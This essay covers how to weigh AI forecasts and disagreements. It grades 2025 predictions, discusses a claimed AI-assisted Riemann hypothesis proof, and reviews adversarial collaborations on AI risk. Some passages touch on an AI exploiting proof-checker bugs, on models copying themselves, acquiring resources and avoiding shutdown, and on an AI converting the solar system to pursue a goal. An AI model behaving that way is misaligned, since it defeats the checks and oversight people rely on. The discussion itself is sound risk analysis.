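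Persistent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. The theorem is still useful, because under it another person's honest probability is evidence about what that person has seen. Someone who gives an informed opponent's probability no weight should be able to say whether the opponent lacks evidence, reasons badly or isn't being sincere.

### Four tests

**What would lower your confidence, and by how much?** Under Bayes's rule, people can't expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in a claim and would go up to 80 percent if next year's model passed some test. If they think the model has a 30 percent chance of passing, a failure must lower their confidence to about 51 percent, because 0.3 × 80 plus 0.7 × 51 is about 60. Anyone who would count a pass as support but wouldn't lower their confidence after a failure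 is breaking the rule.

Few people give numbers like these, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, once did. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky gave more than a 16 percent chance, and Christiano less than 8 percent, that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men equally should then have given Yudkowsky's way of forecasting at least two-thirds of that trust. If AI had failed, Christiano's share would have risen only to about 52 percent. Neither man had thought gold likely, but other people could learn from the result because the two had written down different numbers.

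A result is stronger evidence if the forecaster named it in advance. Suppose there are twenty famous open problems, and that in a given year a broadly capable AI would have a 30 percent chance of solving each one, while a narrow AI would have a 5 percent chance. If a forecaster picks one problem beforehand and AI solves it, the likelihood ratio in favor of broad capability is 6. If the forecaster waits until AI solves one and then calls that problem decisive, the ratio is only about 1.6, because even the narrow AI has a 64 percent chance of solving at least one of the twenty.

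**Do you judge hits and misses by the same standard?** A forecaster who scores successes by the exact wording of the prediction should score failures the same way. Someone who excuses their own missed date because the trend was right should accept the same excuse from an opponent.

**Do your new assumptions yield new predictions?** The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and conditions. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that a person can hold on to any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs, so a failed prediction never forces anyone to give up a theory. In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging theories by the assumptions people add to save them. He called a research programme progressive if its new assumptions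 predict new facts and some of these turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain failures away. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and assumed that there was an unknown planet. From that assumption they worked out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later explained Mercury's deviations by assuming another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

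Both kinds of rescue occur in the scaling debate. When pretraining alone didn't produce reliable reasoning, many advocates of scaling widened the idea to include reinforcement learning. This would have been an empty rescue if it had only explained the shortfall, but it also implied fast progress wherever a computer can check the answer, and that progress came. Doubters explained high test scores by saying that models had memorised the answers. This was also testable, because it implied that models would fail on problems nobody had solved, and by 2026 that had proved false for mathematics.

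### Failed predictions for 2025

Each year Jessica Taylor collects and grades predictions about AI. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve about that year and finds one correct, one partly correct and ten wrong or probably wrong. Most of the wrong ones overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize each. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected AI to score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test on which the best model Taylor cites scored 37 percent. The one correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic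 of deep learning, who said that no system would manage more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of the year.

Taylor warns against reading this as a contest between optimists and sceptics. People who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect striking progress, since those who expect an ordinary year seldom say so. Taylor's own entry erred in the other direction, underestimating how well language models would handle a word puzzle.

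How people respond to a missed prediction is more revealing. In 2022 Musk thought that general AI would most likely arrive by 2029, a forecast that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. He later moved the date to 2025 because the computing power devoted to AI seemed to be growing tenfold every six to nine months, as quoted in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". His date slipped while his confidence rose from "probably" to "for sure". METR's tests in November 2026 still found tasks that people did better than AI. A missed date should make a forecaster trust the method behind it less, unless new evidence makes up for the miss, and Musk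 offered none in his statement.

McLaughlin's miss deserves a milder judgment. If a rival had said 5 percent when McLaughlin said 60, the failure in 2025 would favor the rival by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. But in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. If both forecasters had repeated their figures for 2026, that success would favor McLaughlin by 12 to 1, and the two years together would favor McLaughlin by about 5 to 1.

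The programmer Victor Taelin also made a prediction that was well defined but had the wrong date. Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that Taelin's company would have general AI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin does. The company didn't manage it. Within another year AI systems elsewhere had plainly passed that standard, but few people think this settled whether general AI exists. The definition made the prediction easy to check, but it turned out to cover only a small part of what most people mean by the term.

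A change of view after a missed prediction can be just as visible. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against very short timelines in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, and both conceded in 2023. Barnett had explained his change of mind months earlier, and by 2025 Besiroglu was betting that AI would write papers good enough for a leading mathematics journal within five years.

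### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes it in terms of how many primes there are up to a number n. Under the hypothesis, this count differs by no more than roughly the square root of n from the count expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime.

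The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, by which time dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false one.

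Before any of this, Aaronson expected the proof to stand because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had. His belief rested on evidence, and he also said how it could be wrong. Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. The separate checkers then tested that possibility.

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) reports that days earlier the central estimate for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. People then disagreed about what the proof meant.

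In his post of 22 November, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus calls the result truly amazing but denies that it brings general AI closer. He argues that current AI couldn't have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib's more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no equivalent in biology, business or robotics. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checks would help mathematics more than other fields.

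Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had for three decades named this problem "in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". When AI solved other famous problems, he says, one could still suspect that it was solving only those that happened to be easy for it. He expects the methods to extend to anything that people can definitely test, including ways to improve AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which isn't yet weapons-grade, though the same process may soon produce uranium that is.

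### Applying the tests to both readings

Both men can point to a statement made before the event. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky called a solution to the Riemann hypothesis a dangerous threshold. Häggström adds the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove the hypothesis. This example is weaker, because the scenario is about an AI pursuing a harmless goal without limits and doesn't make the ability to find a proof a warning sign.

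People can also remember past predictions as better than they were. Häggström planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis, but when he checked, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead. Häggström's own recorded prediction, from a seminar in September 2025, was that if anything happened with the Riemann hypothesis in the near term, AI would be involved. He was right, though he gave no date and didn't estimate how likely a solution was.

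Naming a sign in advance prevents people from choosing it afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the sign means what they thought. Marcus compares the proof to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997. The comparison is stronger than he makes it, because chess had been a named sign too. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Claude is different, since the same family of models also writes software and holds conversations. But if the people who chose the Riemann hypothesis pictured an AI working alone, what happened isn't quite what they named, because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

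Marcus's 2024 prediction compares mathematics with other fields, so success in mathematics supports only half of it. The other half needs evidence that progress has been slower elsewhere. There is some, such as METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

Marcus cites the prediction that worked but leaves out another statement from the same year. Häggström reports that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. If AI does best in fields where results can be formally checked, as Marcus's theory holds, that ambition should have seemed fairly reasonable to him. His theory was therefore better at explaining the proof afterwards than at helping him anticipate it.

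The other side also counts selectively. Sutherland also said that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems, and so far no such larger problems have followed. Snider agrees that the proof suggests fast progress but thinks it should not make anyone more pessimistic about human survival. In his view, Claude became a superhuman mathematician while remaining trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks, whereas some pessimists had expected good behaviour to break down as ability grew. A few weeks without disaster are weak evidence, because they are likely on almost any view. Still, someone who counts the proof in favour of the old warnings should also track whether the disasters predicted alongside it happen.

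Neither side says how much any observation would lower its confidence. Yudkowsky places the threat in the "unpredictably immediate future", so no quiet period of any particular length would count against him. His claim that the methods will extend to AI research is easier to test, but he gives no date for it. Marcus generally does better, because his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, based on criteria from Marcus's earlier essays, specifies tasks that AI must complete by the end of 2027. In October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, Marcus also stated two possibilities fairly in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. OpenAI's system could be a real step toward general AI or a clever use of Lean with no generality, and OpenAI had withheld the failure rate and other details that would help to tell which.

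Marcus's appeal to human guidance also has testable consequences. If an expert's guidance is essential, AI working alone should fail on problems of this difficulty. There is evidence both ways:

- Alpöge says that he steered Claude to the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".
- Earlier in 2026 someone at Anthropic asked Claude outright to prove the hypothesis. It failed, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new partial result as a by-product.
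- *Quanta Magazine*, as Torres (2026) relates in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Guidance therefore seems to have mattered for this proof, but it can't explain AI's success in mathematics generally. It would support Marcus's assumption if unguided models failed to solve the hardest remaining problems, and he would have to drop it if they succeeded.

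Some readers may prefer another explanation that Häggström discusses, that the problem was easier than people had thought. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, accepts this but replies that far more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. The explanation is useful only if the person offering it says which other problems are still hard.

The same standard for AI can be an excuse or a test, depending on when someone proposes it. Häggström (2026) recounts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that, a week after the announcement, a colleague told him AI lacks real creativity because no AI has ever *posed* a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. But in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed coming up with "a new Riemann hypothesis" as a benchmark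 for general AI, and guessed that it was three to five years away. Hassabis set this standard before AI had met the easier one, so that charge doesn't apply to him.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree on more than these arguments suggest. Both think that AI becomes very good at tasks whose answers people can check. Suppose the chance of AI proving the hypothesis by the end of 2026 was 10 percent if AI will soon handle most intellectual work, 8 percent if it excels only at checkable tasks, and 0.1 percent if it merely recombines its training text. The proof would then favor the broad view over the recombination view by 100 to 1, but over the checkable-tasks view by only 1.25 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but they show how both men can reasonably keep almost the same views after a historic result. They disagree about whether improving AI is itself a checkable task, and a proof in number theory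 provides little evidence about that.

### "What justifies this induction?"

Demski and Benson-Tilsen had argued about that further step before the mathematics of 2026. Demski gave about a 50 percent chance that general AI capable of rapidly improving itself would exist by 2029. A forecaster who started from Tom Davidson's central prior and counted each calendar year without general AI as a failure would have given it about a 1 percent chance of arriving in those four years. Moving from there to 50 percent takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 90, so it was reasonable to ask what evidence Demski had.

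Benson-Tilsen complained that people who expect general AI soon rarely spell out their argument, and tried to do it for them. In his version, AIs keep succeeding at new tasks but may still do badly at truly novel ones. The argument then predicts that current research will soon produce AIs that succeed at those too, because the list of successes keeps growing. He asked what justified this induction and suggested several assumptions that might lie behind it, each of which would need its own evidence. For example, the tasks AI has mastered may have been getting more novel, or uncreative AI may be able to help human researchers invent creative AI.

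Demski's first argument compared models with stages of schooling, from GPT-1 at elementary-school level in 2018 to Claude 3 Opus at graduate level in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had written it.

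He still expected rapid progress because developers had twice changed methods when the old one was reaching its limits. A model trained to imitate text can at best match what people write. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it again. This is better evidence than the comparison with school grades because it explains how models could pass the human level. But two changes are a small sample. Someone who drops an argument should also say whether their probability fell, because if it didn't, the argument was never supporting it.

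Another participant, Mateusz, objected that Demski had an answer for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named but no reason to think the list was complete. Demski answered that AI researchers can try again after every failure, and that AI doesn't need to overcome all its weaknesses, only those that stop it from speeding up AI research. This answer could pass or fail Lakatos's standard. It lets Demski dismiss failures at most tasks, but it commits him to predicting that AI will quickly get better at AI research, and lasting failure there would count heavily against him.

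Demski and Benson-Tilsen had agreed that models did poorly on novel problems, though this later changed. Benson-Tilsen gave three main reasons for doubt: models performed poorly on novel tasks, needed far more data than people, and applied what they knew unevenly. Demski reported that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they typically assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. Proofs that Lean accepts can't contain this error, which weakens Benson-Tilsen's first reason, at least for mathematics, but not the other two.

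Benson-Tilsen's view is testable because he also wrote that what matters for general intelligence is the ability to originate ideas instead of copying them, as a child does when it works out what a chair is before learning the word. Any truly novel idea, he added, must have been originated in this sense. Alpöge credits Claude with one surprising step in the proof, a proposal about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Two days after the announcement, Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. Tao had said in March that people prize the problem because solving it would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two fields. Mathematicians may need years to work through the proof. If they find a new idea that came from Claude, Benson-Tilsen must count it as original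 by his own definition. If they find only known methods at enormous length, the comparison with Deep Blue will look much better than it does now.

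## Finding the questions that would change minds

Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, neither Marcus nor Yudkowsky had put a number on how far such a result would move him. People who disagree can do better by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter, and by recording in advance what each answer would do to their estimates. To test a candidate, each person writes down four probabilities:

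1. The large claim, such as general AI by the end of 2035.
2. A nearer event, such as an AI learning an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a new employee.
3. The large claim if the nearer event happens.
4. The large claim if it doesn't.

The average of the last two figures, weighted by how likely the event is, must equal the first, because nobody can expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average. If it doesn't, the person needs to change at least one of the four figures.

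### Measuring how much a question matters

An event that would be hugely important can still make a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore weights each possible change of mind by its probability. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define a question's *value of information* as how much a person expects the answer to change their belief.

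In one of their examples, a person gives a catastrophe a 25 percent chance and an earlier event a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, the person's probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 percent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The person has a 20 percent chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of moving up by 4.7, so the average size of the move, regardless of direction, is 7.5 points.

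The institute uses a logarithmic version of this average, because it considers a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent. When a belief moves from p to q,

gain = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much the person expects the move to improve their log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. In the example, the gain is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so this question has about 5 percent of the maximum value. (The institute uses base-10 logarithms, which give the same percentage.)

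A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The *value of discrimination* is the amount by which two people disagree now, minus the amount by which they would disagree on average once they knew the answer. It is positive for a "convergent" crux, which narrows the disagreement, and negative for a "divergent" one, which widens it. The institute measures the disagreement between two probabilities by adding together the gain from moving from the first to the second and the gain from moving back. The average depends on how likely the event is, which the two people may also disagree about, so the institute combines their odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. For instance, odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 combine to even odds.

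Rosenberg and colleagues describe an almost perfect convergent crux, in which Alice and Bob ask whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030:

| Probability of | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Extinction, if the growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction, if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

They disagree about almost nothing except whether the growth will happen, so the answer would remove about 99 percent of their disagreement.

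This works only because Alice and Bob give the event very different probabilities. Two people who give an event the same probability can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. Suppose a believer gives general AI 80 percent, a doubter gives it 20 percent, and both give some nearer event 50 percent. If the event would raise the doubter to 40 percent and leave the believer at 80, the gap would shrink from 60 points to 40. But to average 20 percent, the doubter would have to fall to 0 if the event didn't happen. That would widen the gap to 80, so the average gap would still be 60. A shared crux therefore has to be an event whose probability the two people dispute but whose meaning they broadly agree on. People who make the same predictions about next year won't find a shared crux among next year's events, even if they disagree widely about 2035.

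### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together on a test that both sides accept. The institute organised one in April and May 2023 to follow up a forecasting tournament held the year before. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in that tournament discussed threats to humanity for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. The new project was about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, rather than about scaling. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

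The institute recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four.

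The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Even these small changes were partly a response to news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

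| Probability of | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finding these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined probability for the finding is about 22 percent, so the average gap afterwards is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points. That is one point less than now, and about 5 percent less on the logarithmic measure. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. The gap would narrow only if METR did not find them, which is more likely, because Yael would then become a little less worried.

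The concerned group's median probability that world output will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 was 43 percent, the sceptics' was 2 percent, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some regarded it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, and others as a sign that people could control very powerful AI. On average, learning the answer would push the two groups further apart.

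### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed so strongly. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or didn't understand them. The evidence is mostly against this, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But some participants complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and being able to summarise an argument doesn't prove that someone appreciates how strong it is.

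Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things by 2030, but this accounted for little of the gap. Even when each participant could choose the question most informative to them, the median value was 5 percent of the maximum for the concerned group and 10 percent for the sceptics. Several popular topics, including whether the US economy will grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government will require tests of AI systems before companies deploy them, had no value for the median member of either group. The median forecast that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030 was 10 percent in the concerned group and 20 percent among the sceptics. AI's later success in mathematics therefore surprised most of them, but the answer to this question would have moved the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe by only about four percentage points and the sceptics'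 by 0.02.

The record so far also doesn't show which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament.

The evidence gave more support to the hypothesis that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the median was 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The median concerned participant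 expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

Some of it may also have come from definitions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), wrote that he considers extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone like him would seem much less worried than he is if asked only about extinction.

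The last hypothesis was that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to perish. The concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive, and they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* notes that sceptics also tend to see the world as more resilient. This explanation fits what participants said, but the project did not measure worldviews separately. The best evidence for it is whom each group trusted. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate at all. The sceptics'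 most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

### What carries over to scaling

The method works for any disputed claim, but the figure of 5 percent applies only to this dispute. Events before 2030 provide limited evidence about 2100, while many claims about scaling concern the next ten years. The sceptics also started with probabilities so low that large increases had to be unlikely. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent, whereas someone who gives general AI a 20 percent chance by 2035 could easily double or halve that figure.

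Part of the two groups' long-term disagreement was about scaling. Some sceptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs, while some concerned participants thought that combining or extending existing methods might be enough. In later interviews, two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data in ways similar to people, which gives the scaling disagreement a usable crux.

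The project also showed how unreliable such conditional estimates can be. The concerned participants forecast the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought but 17 percent when they spent about an hour on the question, so the same event went from raising their estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. They also expected new policies to change their minds very little, yet several changed their minds during the project because government attention had increased. Anyone who uses the four probabilities should spend time on them and treat small differences as noise.

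### Whom arguments move

People in other fields who work with their opponents also rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. One said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, which is useful progress that a count of people who switched sides would miss.

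Newcomers are easier to move. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the danger of advanced AI, followed by a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. The whole event took about an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after it. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if development continues largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Prior knowledge made a large difference:

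| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. Their confidence also rose the most. We would expect this if the arguments were good and the experts already knew them, but also if the newcomers hadn't yet heard the best replies. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as under one in which upward and downward moves are equally likely. That ratio is strong evidence that the event moved people upward, but it isn't evidence that they were right to move. Ten self-described experts are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and the audience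 had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A newcomer who becomes confident about scaling after hearing one side should seek out the other side before trusting that confidence. Two people who already know the arguments will probably need new events to change their minds.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble finding such events when they debated the future of AI in late 2021. Both expected AI to transform the world. Christiano expected partly general AIs to do more and more valuable work first, so that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the most abrupt changes came. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence has a core, and that an AI would improve very suddenly once it reached that core, much as human abilities had on the timescale of evolution. Christiano considered evolution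 a weak guide because natural selection produced general intelligence by accident, whereas researchers aim for it and gradually improve whatever they can measure.

These theories mostly made predictions about different things. Christiano extrapolated measured trends. Yudkowsky had no strong rival forecast for measures such as perplexity, because he thought they were a poor guide to what an AI could do. His theory implied a jump but gave no date for it, and until the jump came, the world could look much as Christiano expected. They therefore gave similar probabilities to most near-term events, so none of those events could be a good shared crux.

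To find a difference, they had to work back from their theories to a narrower question: how likely was AI to make a sudden gain on a specific task that people could measure fairly? The International Mathematical Olympiad suited this because it sets new problems every year and has a clear standard for a gold medal, which AI was far from meeting in 2021. This led to the forecasts mentioned earlier, in which Yudkowsky gave AI a more than 16 percent chance of gold by the end of 2025 and Christiano gave it less than 8 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted the first gold medal in 2035, and experts in 2030.

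The question looked like a weak crux before it was resolved, though the result was welcome evidence about the two forecasters. For someone who trusted both men equally and took their probabilities of a gold medal to be 16 and 8 percent, the question's value of information was only about 1 percent of the maximum, because the most likely result, no gold medal, would hardly have changed that person's view.

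The medal also didn't settle the larger dispute. A rapid gain in mathematics fits Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden jumps, but it also fits steady progress along a trend that Christiano had misjudged. For the medal to be a full crux, each man would also have had to state how likely he thought an abrupt takeoff was if AI won gold and if it didn't. A related result slightly favored Christiano. He had given AI a less than 4 percent chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, and the systems that reached gold in 2025 failed to solve it.

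### Candidate cruxes for scaling

The table below applies the method to scaling. The large claim is that AI will match people across most intellectual work by the end of 2035. A believer gives this an 80 percent chance and a doubter 20 percent, so they begin 60 points apart. The nearer events would all have to happen by the end of 2028. The probabilities are illustrative, and each event would need precise wording before anyone could judge whether it had happened.

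| Nearer event | Believer: chance of event | Believer: general AI if it happens / if not | Doubter: chance of event | Doubter: general AI if it happens / if not | Average gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss keeps to a curve fitted in advance | 90% | 82% / 62% | 85% | 21% / 14% | 59 |
| AI solves another famous mathematics problem from a single prompt | 95% | 81% / 61% | 90% | 21% / 11% | 59 |
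| Compute for the largest training run less than doubles in two years | 10% | 50% / 83% | 25% | 8% / 24% | 57 |
| AI, without human direction, invents a training method that cuts compute tenfold | 50% | 92% / 68% | 15% | 50% / 15% | 50 |
| Experts who don't know the source prefer AI's work to professionals' on tasks that need judgment | 70% | 88% / 61% | 30% | 40% / 11% | 49 |
| AI learns unfamiliar office jobs with about as much practice as a new employee | 60% | 92% / 62% | 10% | 65% / 15% | 41 |

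Loss curves and mathematical proofs are the least useful tests here, despite the attention they get, because both people expect the same results. Failure would be informative, especially to the believer, but neither thinks it likely. A slowdown in compute would lower both estimates and narrow the gap between them, since the believer's would fall much more, but both people consider it fairly unlikely.

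The three strongest candidate questions come from doubts that people have already stated. The strongest version of the sceptical view is that current systems can't invent the architecture that would reach general AI. A tenfold improvement that AI found by itself would be strong evidence against this. Abram Demski's case for early dates also depends on AI getting better at AI research. The question about judgment tests Marcus's view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed for them in 2026, which gives doubters some current evidence for a low figure.

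The question about office jobs does best because many doubters share an objection. Sutton, Bouchard, Benson-Tilsen and Patel's Skeptic all argue, in different ways, that current AI learns poorly from new experience. If AI learned unfamiliar jobs quickly, the gap would fall to 27 points. If it still couldn't do so by the end of 2028, the gap would fall to 47, mostly because the believer would lose confidence. Either answer would narrow the disagreement, which wasn't true of METR's question for Blake and Yael.

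Real opponents would probably report smaller effects. The imaginary doubter agrees that fast learning would make general AI likely, but a real doubter might reply that most intellectual work also requires personal relationships or legal responsibility. In that case, the real doubter should enter a lower figure now, before any such AI exists, and the question may no longer be a crux for that pair.

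The reductions in the last column also can't be added up, because an AI that learns quickly would probably do better at tasks that need judgment. To allow for this, each person would have to give a probability of general AI for every combination of answers. Six questions have 64 combinations, so it makes more sense to pick the two best questions and give probabilities for their four combinations.

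## Writing predictions that can be settled

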